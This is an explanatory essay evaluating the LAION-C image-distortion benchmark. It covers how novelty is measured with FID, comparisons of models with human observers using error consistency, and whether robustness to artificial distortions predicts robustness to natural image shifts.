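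The baseline's almost equal errors suggest that the losses don't arise just because the new benchmark is harder. The researchers also tested five networks that don't get their robustness mainly from augmentation. Three made fewer errors on the new benchmark, one stayed level, and one's error rate rose from 38.1% to 39.2%. That last network was trained on a huge collection of hashtagged social-media photographs, so it is the closest of the five to a web-scale model. Its small loss suggests that exposure has at most a slight effect, but a single network is weak evidence.

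Blue noise, one of the ten chosen distortions, is similar in concept to impulse noise, and every augmentation method helped with it. But the features placed it far from everything in ImageNet-C, which Mintun and colleagues call a possible failure of their measure. The search also maximised distance from ImageNet-C without comparing the distortions with any training set, so it can't show that they are rare on the web.

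### The scores and distances reported for LAION-C

Li and colleagues cite three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is novel: the search for ImageNet-C-like pictures in LAION, model accuracy, and a distance between sets of images.

Li and colleagues compared models' accuracy on LAION-C with their accuracy on a version of ImageNet-C that uses the same 16 classes. Models averaged about 60% or more on ImageNet-C, even at its higher severity levels, and much less on LAION-C. The overall LAION-C score is the average over its six distortions and five severity levels.

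| Model | First trained on | ImageNet accuracy | LAION-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | a merged set of 30 million images | 89.8% | 67.5% |
| EVA02-L | a merged set of 38 million images | 90.1% | 66.8% |
| ViT-L | OpenAI's 400 million web pictures | 88.3% | 57.8% |
| ViT-H | LAION-2B | 88.6% | 57.3% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | LAION-2B | 88.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | not public | – | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not public | – | 50.2% |
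| ViT-B, 16-pixel patches | a larger version of ImageNet | 85.5% | 47.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 42.3% |
| ViT-B, 32-pixel patches | LAION-2B | 85.4% | 36.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2% | 19.9% |

These models are old. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and the Gemini version from September 2024, and the paper that introduced EVA-G appeared in 2023. As of October 2026, there seem to be no published LAION-C scores for newer multimodal models. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests more recent models, such as Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, but on different distortions. *Back to Source* (Yang, Chen and Huang, 2026) uses LAION-C to test methods that adapt a medium-sized vision transformer while it is running, so its results give little indication of how current frontier models would score. It is therefore unknown whether LAION-C is still hard for the best models.

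For the distance, Li and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which researchers devised in 2017 to judge image generators. A network turns every image in two sets into features. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the features and Σ₁ and Σ₂ their covariance matrices, then

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

The first term compares the centres of the two sets, and the second compares how their features spread. With features from a CLIP model, the FID to LAION is about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. FID is a squared distance, so the distances themselves are about 8.4 and 6.3, and LAION-C is only roughly a third farther from LAION than ImageNet-C is.

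### Hard and new are different properties

Li and colleagues argue that models with almost perfect accuracy on a test set either generalise very well or were trained on something similar. If the same models do much worse on another test set, that set is probably further from their training data. They offer this drop in accuracy as a proxy for distance from the training data, but I think it is a weak one.

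Accuracy also falls when a distortion destroys information, as Stickers does at its highest level. The designers preferred distortions that models failed on, so low scores were likely from the start.

Some common distortions also remain hard. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) tests OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, a model from an open-source reimplementation of CLIP, at the middle severity level of ImageNet-C. The model's accuracy is 75.8% with changed brightness, but only 54.7% with frost and 51.8% with zoom blur. Another CLIP model, in *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), scores 13.0% on Gaussian noise and averages 25.7% across ImageNet-C. (These tests use ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the scores aren't comparable with LAION-C's.) Difficulty is therefore not a reliable measure of novelty, since it would rank noise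 among the distortions newest to CLIP models, even though noisy pictures are easy to find in LAION.

ViT-H scores high on Luminance Checkerboard either because it can handle a new distortion or because LAION contains images similar enough to help, and the scores are not enough to determine which.

In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. Mild distortion sometimes raised accuracy while making the probabilities the models assigned to the possible answers less reliable. Some of the gain in accuracy came from unstable switches from a wrong answer to the right one.

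Comparing models trained with and without LAION would be more informative than the absolute scores. Two ViT-B models in the table have almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but the one trained on LAION-2B scores 36.4% on LAION-C, while the one trained on a larger version of ImageNet scores 47.1%. If LAION held many useful examples of these distortions, one might expect the LAION-2B model to score higher. The result is only modest evidence that LAION-C's distortions are novel, because the LAION-2B model also divides its pictures into coarser patches, which could lower its score a lot on pictures where only small details survive.

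Li and colleagues also report that accuracy varies more on LAION-C than on other OOD sets. Its standard deviation across nine LAION-trained models is about 27%, compared with an average of about 10% on the other sets. They present this as a sign that LAION-C distinguishes models better, but the calculation seems to include variation between intensity levels. The overall scores of the four LAION-trained models in the table have a standard deviation of only about 10 points. ViT-H's scores alone have a standard deviation of about 28 points across the intensity levels of the four distortions for which its published scores agree. Sets of sketches or unusual photographs lack this source of variation because they have no intensity levels. The 27% is therefore poor evidence that LAION-C separates models better, and a wide spread wouldn't show that its distortions are new.

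Among 40 models that score at least 60% on ImageNet-C, Li and colleagues found a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.66 between ImageNet-C and LAION-C. Ignoring ties, the two benchmarks put about 83% of model pairs in the same order. LAION-C therefore adds some information, but a model's ImageNet-C score already predicts much of its relative rank. This may be because ImageNet-C still measures some general robustness in web-trained models, or because larger and better-trained models do well on both.

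### What the Fréchet distance leaves out

FID compares whole sets by their means and covariances, so it is similar to the mean-based distance that failed in the mixing experiment. With a single feature, FID reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². Suppose, as an invented example, that LAION images average 0 on this feature, photo mosaics average 8, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If LAION has no mosaics, the FID between the mosaics and LAION is 64. If one LAION image in a thousand is a mosaic, which would be about 2.3 million images in LAION-2B, the FID only falls to 63.9.

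A high FID thus shows that LAION-C images differ from typical LAION images, which is already obvious for a picture covered with 1,200 stickers. A small part of LAION could still contain enough similar pictures to help a model, and the mixing experiment suggests that whether it does matters more for accuracy than the difference from a typical image.

The second term of FID, which compares covariances, can also rise because a distortion damages the pictures. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work which found that stronger distortion shrinks the variance of CLIP's features, both within and between classes, so the features of different pictures bunch together. *Mint* (2025) found that CLIP's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C falls as the variance between classes shrinks, with a correlation of 0.95. When features bunch together, their covariance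 no longer matches LAION's and the FID tends to rise. Identical grey rectangles would have no variance and could have a very high FID, but they would be useless as a test. Part of the difference between 70 and 40 may therefore reflect how badly LAION-C damages its pictures.

A distortion can also raise FID without doing any harm. *Back to Source* treats a distortion as a shift that moves the features of all images in roughly the same direction, and tries to undo that shift. If a distortion only shifted features this way, FID would grow with the square of the shift's size, but the features of a dog image and a chair image would remain as far apart as before.

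The choice of features adds to the uncertainty. Udandarao, Burg and colleagues found that CLIP's embeddings separate ordinary noise and blur poorly but clearly separate cut-up and reshuffled pictures. Any distance based on CLIP would then tend to rate ImageNet-C as close and much of LAION-C as far. This might be a sign of exposure, since a model trained on many blurred pictures may learn to ignore blur, or it might be because blur leaves the object's outline intact. Repeating the measurement with a network trained only on clean photographs would help to separate these explanations.

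Each FID pools several types of distortion, 15 for ImageNet-C and six for LAION-C. Distortions that move the features in opposite directions partly cancel out in the pooled mean. A few individual ImageNet-C types could well be farther from LAION than the mildest levels of Luminance Checkerboard. FID also depends on what the pictures show. Li and colleagues restricted ImageNet-C to their 16 classes for the accuracy comparison, but they don't say whether they did so for FID. If they didn't, some of the 30-point gap could come from differences in the objects shown.

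### Undistorted photographs are also unlike LAION

Both benchmarks start from ImageNet photographs, which already differ from typical web pictures. Shirali and Hardt (2025), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, tried to recreate ImageNet by searching the captions of LAION-400M. They kept an image if its caption contained a name of an ImageNet class and closely matched that class's definition. This gave them 822,000 images from 915 classes.

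Networks trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on the new collection. CLIP's accuracy differed by only about two points between the collections, so the new images don't seem to be harder in themselves. But in almost two thirds of the classes, the LAION images resemble one another significantly less than the ImageNet images do. Shirali and Hardt's explanation is that ImageNet's annotators looked at each candidate image and tended to keep typical views of an object, while the LAION images were selected by their captions alone.

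Part of each FID (70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C) therefore comes from the difference between undistorted ImageNet photographs and LAION, but Li and colleagues don't report how much. If the undistorted photographs had an FID of 10 to LAION, the distortions would account for roughly 60 points in LAION-C and 30 in ImageNet-C. If they had an FID of 35, the distortions would account for roughly 35 and 5. FIDs don't add up exactly, so these figures are only a guide. LAION-C is farther from LAION in both cases, but ImageNet-C's distortions would have moved the photographs a long way in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

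### How to test novelty better

The easiest improvement is to also compute the distance from the 4,368 undistorted photographs to LAION, using the same network and the same LAION sample. All other distances could then be compared with that one.

An evaluator should measure the distance of each distortion separately at every severity level. Mintun's vectors suit this well because subtracting the clean version of each photograph removes most of the influence of its content. The evaluator could plot the length of each vector against the error of a network trained only on clean ImageNet pictures. Distortions that have long vectors but cause few errors, as Luminance Checkerboard might, would be good candidates for distortions that are new but leave the picture readable.

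The same plot can be used to compare distortions of equal difficulty, as Mintun and colleagues did. Suppose a network trained only on ImageNet is 50% accurate on both fog and Glitched, at some severity of each. If a web-trained model gets 85% on the fog and 65% on Glitched, web data helped much more with the fog, as we would expect if LAION contained fog and no glitches. If it gets 80% on both, exposure to the distortions is a less likely explanation for the improvement. The comparison should cover many pairs of distortions, since a larger network may be better suited to one distortion in a pair for other reasons.

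An embedding search for each picture's nearest neighbours could then find rare examples that FID misses. People would check whether the neighbours share the distortion or only show the same object. The search has to cover the whole corpus, because a small sample can easily miss the closest match. Before trusting an empty result, the evaluator could hide 1,000 mosaics in a copy of the corpus and count how many the search finds. If it finds only 50, then finding none in LAION would be weak evidence that there are none.

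None of this shows whether the neighbours helped the model. Testing that would require retraining a model with and without them, as *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* did with drawings. For Mosaic, one could remove everything that resembles a photo mosaic from the training data, then add back 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 captioned mosaics in separate training runs. This would repeat the mixing experiment with web data. If accuracy on Mosaic jumps after 1,000 examples and LAION holds many more, Mosaic isn't new to LAION-trained models in any useful sense. If 100,000 examples make no difference, a few real mosaics in LAION are harmless. Six such series would be expensive, so it makes sense to start with the distortions that most resemble existing web images, probably Mosaic and Glitched.

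### Keeping distortions new after release

Li and colleagues have published LAION-C's images and evaluation code. This lets others check the results, but it also starts to make the benchmark less novel. Later web crawls can include copies of the images, and developers can select models by their LAION-C scores, which favours models that happen to handle these six distortions well.

The request not to train on LAION-C offers only partial protection. A developer could follow it and still, perhaps for unrelated reasons, add an augmentation that resembles one of the distortions, such as pasting pieces of other photographs over training pictures. Networks in the motion-blur experiment gained from this kind of accidental resemblance. Mintun and colleagues recommend treating similar augmentations with the same care as identical ones. For LAION-C, this would require developers to disclose their augmentations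 and an evaluator to measure how close each comes to the six distortions.

Methods that adapt during testing need separate treatment. *Back to Source* updates part of a model on batches of distorted test images, without using their labels. This is a legitimate way to handle bad images, but by the later batches the model has seen the distortion many times. Its score then measures how fast it adapts, so it isn't comparable to the scores of models that stay fixed.

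Every LAION-C distortion is a program, so anyone can generate new pictures, for example with different stickers in different places. New pictures prevent a model from scoring well by memorising the published ones, but the kind of distortion stays the same. ViT-H improved greatly after fine-tuning on other photographs with LAION-C's distortions, so a model trained on one batch of stickers would be well prepared for the next, and restoring novelty would require new kinds of distortion.

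Mintun and colleagues suggest holding back some kinds of distortion. They compare robustness to an ordinary learning problem in which the augmentations are the training set and the distortions are the test set. ImageNet-C then has only 15 test items and LAION-C has six, so a result can depend heavily on which distortions the designers included. EVA-G leads EVA02-L by 67.5% to 66.8% on LAION-C, but without Stickers, EVA02-L would lead by 72.0% to 70.3%. Standard practice in machine learning would be to develop methods on one group of distortions and report results on another, dissimilar group. Mintun and colleagues say ImageNet-C's four extra distortions don't serve this purpose because they are too similar to the main ones.

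An independent group could keep the second group of programs private and run submitted models itself. Outsiders then couldn't check that the pictures are readable or that the labels are right. If a model is available only through a company's servers, the evaluators would also have to send the pictures to that company, which could keep them. As a compromise, they could use each set of pictures for a limited time and then publish it, along with the evidence that it was readable and far from the training data. They would run the same few older models on every new set, so that a drop in scores caused by a harder set isn't mistaken for a decline in robustness.

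The sampling procedure behind ImageNet-C-bar could supply such sets. A designer would select, from a large pool, distortions that lie far from both LAION and all published benchmarks, while holding fixed the error of a network trained only on ImageNet. People would still have to invent the distortions in the pool, and the supply of ones that are new, readable and unlike one another may be smaller than it seems. The 30 that Mintun and colleagues started with included blue noise, which was new by their measure but which existing augmentations handled well.

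## Comparing models with human observers

Fine-tuning a network can show that a distorted picture still contains clues to its label, but people may not be able to see those clues. Human observers provide a more direct check. If they choose "dog" for stickered dogs far more often than chance, the dogs are still recognisable and the label still fits.

Human data also give designers a reference that doesn't depend on a model's training set. A model may improve on fog because its developers collected more foggy photographs, but those photographs don't change how well people do. People have had plenty of exposure too, from a lifetime of looking through fences, leaves and wet windows. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) point out that a person has no finite, controlled training set, so the usual definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) doesn't work for people. The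 researchers instead measure how far a distortion lowers human accuracy.

### The LAION-C experiment

Li and colleagues recruited 20 university students with normal or corrected vision and excluded one who reported extreme tiredness. The remaining 19 sat in a dark cabin, 65 cm from a monitor, with their chins on a rest. In each trial they looked at a distorted picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, each representing a different class.

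The students first practised on 90 other ImageNet photographs. Half were undistorted, and the rest had distortions that didn't appear in the main experiment, so nobody could adapt to the test distortions beforehand. Each student then classified ten blocks of 60 pictures, for a total of 11,400 trials across all students.

Each set of five blocks used one kind of distortion, with intensity levels and classes mixed. This implies that each student saw only two of the six distortions and about six students saw each distortion. This gives about 1,900 human answers per distortion, or 380 per intensity level. No picture has more than one human answer.

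The next table compares the students with EVA-G, the model with the highest overall score, and with the best of the 18 models on each distortion.

| Distortion | Average observer | Best observer | EVA-G | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 53.6% (EVA02-L) |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 58.2% (EVA02-L) |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 78.2% (EVA02-L) |
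| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 98.6% (ViT-L) |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 81.0% (EVA-G) |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 53.4% (EVA-G) |
| Average | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 70.5% |

EVA-G beats the average observer by 20.5 points overall, but nearly all of this lead comes from Luminance Checkerboard, Geometric Shapes and Stickers. On Mosaic and Glitched, it does about as well as the average observer and worse than the best one. EVA-G and EVA02-L both beat the average observer on Vertical Lines, although people did better than every model at the strongest level.

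GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both beat the average observer on Luminance Checkerboard, Geometric Shapes and Stickers, but do worse on Mosaic and Glitched.

On every distortion, people's accuracy is well above the 6.25% expected from guessing, so at least some of the pictures are recognisable in each case. But accuracy is averaged over five levels, so it doesn't show that people can recognise pictures at the strongest levels. Someone who got 44% right at the three mildest levels of Stickers and guessed at the other two would also average about 29%.

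### Choosing the best observer and the best model

The 55.2% figure is the average of the best human score on each distortion. Those scores must come from at least three people, since each student saw only two distortions.

Luck also raises the best observer's score. If six equally able people each classify 300 pictures, chance alone will typically put the best three or four points above the group's average. The actual gap is about eight points, so some of it probably reflects real differences between people. But Li and colleagues don't make clear whether they chose the best observer once per distortion or separately at each level. If they chose at each level, each choice depended on only 60 pictures per person, and luck could explain most of the gap.

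Luck affects the models' scores much less, because most models classified 21,840 pictures per distortion. But the last column still combines the strengths of different models by taking the best one for each distortion, so it averages 70.5%, while EVA-G averages only 67.5%. The fairest simple comparison is between one model and the average observer. Nine of the 18 models score higher overall than the average observer, two of them by less than one point.

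*DistortBench* (2026) tests whether vision-language models can name the distortion in a picture. Its results show that the choice of human score can change whether a model beats people. The best of its 18 models was right 61.9% of the time, slightly better than the average person (60.2%) but worse than the majority vote of several people (65.7%). The vote covered only 233 pictures, so the model's deficit is uncertain.

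The choice of pictures can also favour people or machines. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses a 2016 experiment in which researchers cropped or blurred photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. The last small reduction lowered human accuracy by 71 percentage points but machine accuracy by only 14, and the researchers concluded that people use visual features that machines lack. When other researchers chose the crops based on a network's performance, the network's accuracy dropped more than people's. Human accuracy had fallen sharply in the first experiment partly because its pictures were chosen at the point where people fail.

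LAION-C has a milder version of this problem, because each distortion's top level is the strength at which either people or ViT-B fell to chance. If people failed first, the upper levels may include many pictures that only models can classify, which makes models look better on average, and the opposite can happen if ViT-B failed first. An evaluator could avoid this by comparing the distortion strengths at which people and models reach the same accuracy, such as 50%.

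### Viewing time, practice and image size

Li and colleagues gave people 2.5 seconds per picture, much longer than in earlier experiments. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, to limit people to roughly one quick pass of visual processing, as in the networks. With 2.5 seconds, people can move their eyes around the picture and reconsider a first impression. The extra time makes the models' lead on LAION-C more impressive. Some people might still do better with half a minute, or without a chin rest to stop them moving back, since photo mosaics are often easier to recognise from further away.

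The two-second limit for answering may have lowered people's scores by a few points, since a person can run out of time while a model always gives an answer. Li and colleagues don't say how they counted missed answers. They also paid a small bonus for each block in which someone passed a 90% threshold. If the threshold referred to correct answers, the bonus can't have motivated many people, since even the best observer averaged only 78.7% on the easiest distortion.

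Each student saw 300 pictures with the same distortion and may have improved with practice, while the models stayed fixed. Comparing the students' accuracy in the first and fifth blocks would show whether they did. However, the 16 models other than GPT-4o and Gemini had all trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and LAION-C takes its pictures from ImageNet's validation set. These models had over a million examples of how ImageNet's objects and backgrounds usually look, whereas the students had only the practice pictures. This advantage can't fully explain the models' lead on Luminance Checkerboard, Geometric Shapes and Stickers if GPT-4o and Gemini didn't train on ImageNet, but their training data are secret.

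Image size probably matters less. The pictures covered five degrees of the students' field of view, or about 225 pixels on that monitor, which is almost exactly the original size. EVA-G takes 560-pixel images, so the program presumably enlarged the pictures for it. Enlarging adds no information but gives the model more patches. However, ViT-L takes 224-pixel images and gets 98.6% on Luminance Checkerboard.

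### From a human lead to a model lead

In the 2018 experiments, people did better than three ImageNet-trained networks on nearly every distortion. As the images became more distorted, people continued to spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 classes, while the networks increasingly favoured a few. ResNet-152, for example, classified almost every image with strong noise as a bottle.

Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on distorted pictures. The networks consistently beat people on the distortions they had trained on, but did poorly on others. A model can therefore beat people on a distortion because it has trained on it, without being more robust in general.

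Three years later, the human lead had largely disappeared. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people, who gave 85,120 answers on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and various kinds of noise and blur. The best models were more accurate than the people on most of the sets. Larger training sets, of up to about a billion images, helped more than new network designs.

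But those 17 sets were designed as OOD tests for ImageNet-trained models, so some of the gain may have come from seeing similar distortions in training. On LAION-C, the best models match or beat people even on distortions they have probably never encountered. Li and colleagues conclude that these models have actually become better at handling unexpected images.

The Stickers scores only weakly support this conclusion. Apart from GPT-4o and Gemini, whose training methods are not public, only the four models with masked training beat the average observer, so their lead may come from training that resembled the test.

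Luminance Checkerboard and Geometric Shapes provide better evidence. ViT-L, which had no masked training, beats the average observer by 45 points on Luminance Checkerboard and by 21 on Geometric Shapes. Unless the web contains many similar pictures, this suggests that ViT-L can handle new distortions.

### Whether people and models fail on the same pictures

Two observers can have the same accuracy and still fail on completely different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to measure how much their successes and failures coincide. Suppose observers i and j are right with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$. If their errors were independent, they would be both right or both wrong on this share of the pictures:

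$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_ip_j+(1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

Error consistency compares this with the share actually observed, $c_{\text{obs}}$:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A κ of 1 means the two observers fail on exactly the same pictures, 0 means they agree as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

Suppose a person gets 50 of 100 pictures right and a model gets 70 right. By chance, both would be right on 35 and both wrong on 15, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.50. If both are actually right on 42 and both wrong on 22, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.64, and κ is (0.64 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.28.

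Even if the model were right on every picture the person got right, the two would still disagree on the 20 extra pictures the model got right. Then $c_{\text{obs}}$ would be 0.80 and κ would be 0.60, the highest possible κ for this pair.

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues found that people agreed well beyond chance about which pictures were hard, and that 16 standard networks agreed with one another even more. But agreement between people and networks was close to chance (κ near zero) for line drawings and for pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The large 2021 comparison again found that people and models made different errors, although in many cases more training data made their errors more similar.

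For LAION-C, Li and colleagues give a range of 0 to 0.4 between models and people in the main text, but 0.15 to 0.45 in a figure caption. They say their findings match earlier results and conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

### What a low or high κ can mean

κ may be low only because one side is much more accurate than the other. On Luminance Checkerboard, EVA-G is right 97.2% of the time and the average observer 53.1%. With all levels pooled, κ between them can't exceed about 0.06, even if the observer also fails on every picture that EVA-G gets wrong. On Geometric Shapes the limit is about 0.22. A low κ on these two distortions therefore adds little to what the accuracies already show. Mosaic and Glitched are better for finding differences in strategy, because people and the best models are about equally accurate on them.

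A high κ can also mislead if it combines easy and hard pictures. Suppose two observers are each right on 90% of mild pictures and 10% of severe ones, with independent errors within each group. κ is then 0 when computed separately for mild and severe pictures. Over an equal mixture of the two, however, the observers are both right or both wrong 82% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from their overall accuracy, so κ is 0.64 only because both find severe pictures harder.

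Li and colleagues say they compared each model with one list of all the human answers, which suggests that they combined the levels. The 2021 comparison calculated κ separately for each distortion and level before averaging, so the similar range may be a coincidence.

A bigger problem is that LAION-C has only one human answer per picture, so nobody can calculate how consistent people are with one another. A κ of 0.3 between a model and a person would be low if two people typically reached 0.6, but normal if two people also reached 0.3. Xu and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 data and found that no model's errors matched people's nearly as closely as people's errors matched each other's. They left out distortion levels at which people guessed, because agreement between people also collapses there.

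They also found that the ranking of models changes with difficulty. Convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, made more human-like errors than vision transformers on moderately hard pictures, but less human-like errors on very hard ones. This change would not show up in a single κ calculated over all difficulty levels.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, list LAION-C among the studies that reported κ without confidence intervals. Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel worked on both papers. In the 2025 paper's simulations, the 95% confidence interval for a single κ was about 0.2 wide even with 400 trials, roughly the size of the gap between people and models in the 2021 data. Klein, Meven and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy around 75%. They also reanalysed the 2021 data and confirmed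 that people agree more with one another than with models, but most differences between neighbouring models in the ranking were too small to be reliable.

LAION-C has 380 answers for each combination of distortion and level, so its individual κ values would be similarly imprecise, but an average over all thirty combinations would be much more reliable. The researchers could get a human baseline by asking a second group to classify the same pictures.

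### Whether unlike strategies make the test invalid

Li and colleagues argue that the best models succeed through "super-human strategies", using many different cues, probably including the background. On this view, a higher LAION-C score now means less human-like vision. They see this as progress, because a model with several ways to recognise a picture doesn't fail when one cue disappears.

This is a good argument for robustness, but it fits poorly with the benchmark's second requirement, that distortions test features relevant to recognising objects, because the background isn't part of the object.

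However, a model whose strategy differs from people's can still depend on the object. On the milder levels of Luminance Checkerboard, people may struggle because the harsh contrast between cells distracts them from the surviving texture and outline, while a model can compensate for that contrast. In that case the model extracts real features of the object better than people do, and its lead is no reason to reject the distortion. Neither people's failure nor a model's success on a picture proves whether the object is still visible.

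The human data are therefore most useful for Glitched, where the average observer recognises 71% of the pictures, and for Mosaic, where they recognise about half. For Geometric Shapes and Stickers, people fail on about two thirds of the pictures or more, so their answers don't show what the models are using. If people also took a background-only test and did much worse on it than models, context would probably explain part of the models' lead.

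### Pictures for which people decide what counts as right

LAION-C takes its correct answers from the original photographs and makes people and models choose a class even when they can't recognize anything in the image. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) instead let people judge when a name no longer fits. Their Novel Visual References Dataset contains 90 things, each with an invented name. Some are familiar, some combine familiar parts and some are entirely new. A program gradually alters each one, for example by changing its texture, bending its shape or removing parts.

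Thirty people made 2,400 judgments of 800 pairs of original and altered pictures, rating from 1 to 7 whether both pictures could have the same name. Five vision-language models, including GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did the same task. People and models broadly agreed about which changes mattered most, with rank correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.9. Changes to shape and parts mattered more than changes to texture.

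The models were much more likely than people to keep an object's name as it was distorted. Halfway through the sequences that bent the shape or removed parts, people's ratings had fallen below 3 on average, while most models still gave ratings between 4 and 6. This may partly reflect a general bias toward agreement. When shown pairs of completely different objects, one of the models, Qwen2-VL, gave a rating of 6 in 30% of cases.

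These ratings don't measure recognition accuracy, and the changes alter the object itself, whereas LAION-C's distortions mostly cover or scramble a picture of it. The results therefore can't confirm or refute LAION-C's, but they suggest it would be useful for LAION-C to let people and models answer "I can't tell". If most people chose that answer for the pictures with the strongest Stickers distortion while a model confidently named a boat, researchers would know to check those pictures for background clues.

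## Whether results on artificial distortions carry over to natural images

A company that wants a model to recognise boats on harbour cameras has to worry about fog, spray on the lens and low sun, but its cameras will never produce a boat made of small pictures of other things. If a model scores 54% on Mosaic, the company knows how the model handles photo mosaics and perhaps nothing else. This objection is stronger if robustness consists of many separate skills. Raising a model's LAION-C score might then make it better at recognising objects partly covered by stickers, but no better, or even worse, at recognising them in fog.

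Li and colleagues reply that LAION-C is a "proxy for unseen challenges". A deployed model will receive some inputs that nobody foresaw, and testers can't collect those in advance. They can collect images of fog and spray, but web-scale training data probably includes both. An artificial distortion is a reasonable substitute for an unforeseen input because it is at least likely to be new to the model.

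This reply assumes that models which handle one kind of unfamiliar image well also handle others well. Researchers can test this by comparing many models' scores on artificial distortions with their scores on natural shifts, which are changes in how images were made or collected. Li and colleagues don't report whether the models that do best on LAION-C also do best on datasets with natural shifts, so most of the evidence comes from older distortions and older models.

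### Separating robustness from ordinary accuracy

Suppose model A gets 80% of ordinary test photographs right and 75% of some harder set, while model B gets 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on the harder set, but it also loses 14 points where A loses five. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, dealt with this by first working out how accurate a model ought to be on the harder set, given its ordinary accuracy. They took 78 standard ImageNet models and fitted a line to the two accuracies on a logit scale, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)):

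$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x)=a\operatorname{logit}(x)+b$$

Here x is a model's ordinary accuracy and β(x) the accuracy that the line predicts for the harder set. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Before CLIP existed, the researchers tested 204 models under 213 conditions, including 38 image distortions and seven natural shifts. Many of the models were trained specifically for robustness, and 30 were trained on much more data than ImageNet contains, in some cases a billion Instagram photographs.

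Models with high effective robustness to distortions had little advantage on ImageNet-V2, a set of newer photographs collected using ImageNet's original method. The correlation between robustness to distortions and robustness on ImageNet-V2 was 0.24, and for adversarial attacks it was −0.05. No single distortion consistently predicted robustness to all the natural shifts. Brightness and Gaussian blur were better predictors than most, but training on them did not give models substantial effective robustness on newly collected photographs.

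This is good evidence against treating an ImageNet-C average as a general measure of robustness. It is weaker evidence that distortion tests are useless, because nearly every model's effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was close to zero, so no test could correlate strongly with it. The best result that Taori and colleagues cite for extra training data reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. There is also no obvious reason why resistance to noise should help with new, ordinary photographs.

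Effective robustness can also mislead when read alone. In a test of small changes between neighbouring video frames, adversarial training raised it by 6.7 points on average, but the ResNet-50 networks trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the same network without the training. They exceeded the accuracy predicted for them only because their low ordinary accuracy made that prediction low.

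### When a distortion resembles the natural problem

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) challenged an early version of Taori's conclusion. They mainly tested versions of ResNet-50 on new sets of natural images, one of which contains 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. The table shows how a ResNet-50's errors changed when they added the augmentation methods DeepAugment and AugMix.

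| Test set | ResNet-50 | With DeepAugment and AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, 200 classes | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| ImageNet-R (renditions of the same classes) | 63.9% | 53.2% |
| ImageNet-C's four blurs | 65% | 45% |
| Real blurry photographs | 58.7% | 51.7% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong) | 97.8% | 96.1% |

The gain on real blur is about a third of the gain on artificial blur, so ImageNet-C correctly predicted an improvement but overestimated its size. The networks also rank in nearly the same order on both kinds of blur, with a rank correlation of about 0.95 across the nine versions of ResNet-50 in the paper's blur comparison.

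The gain on ImageNet-R is more surprising, since neither method turns photographs into cartoons or embroidery. Hendrycks and colleagues think varied augmentation makes a network rely less on texture, which differs between photographs and renditions. Taori and colleagues found the same exception, measuring an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R for the combined method. The two groups therefore disagree more about how much weight to give the results than about the results themselves.

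On other natural shifts, augmentation hardly helped. A ResNet-50 trained on North American shopfronts had a 56.7% error rate on French ones. AugMix reduced this to 55.4%, and DeepAugment increased it to 59.1%. French shops have different architecture, and training on distorted textures does not prepare a network for that difference.

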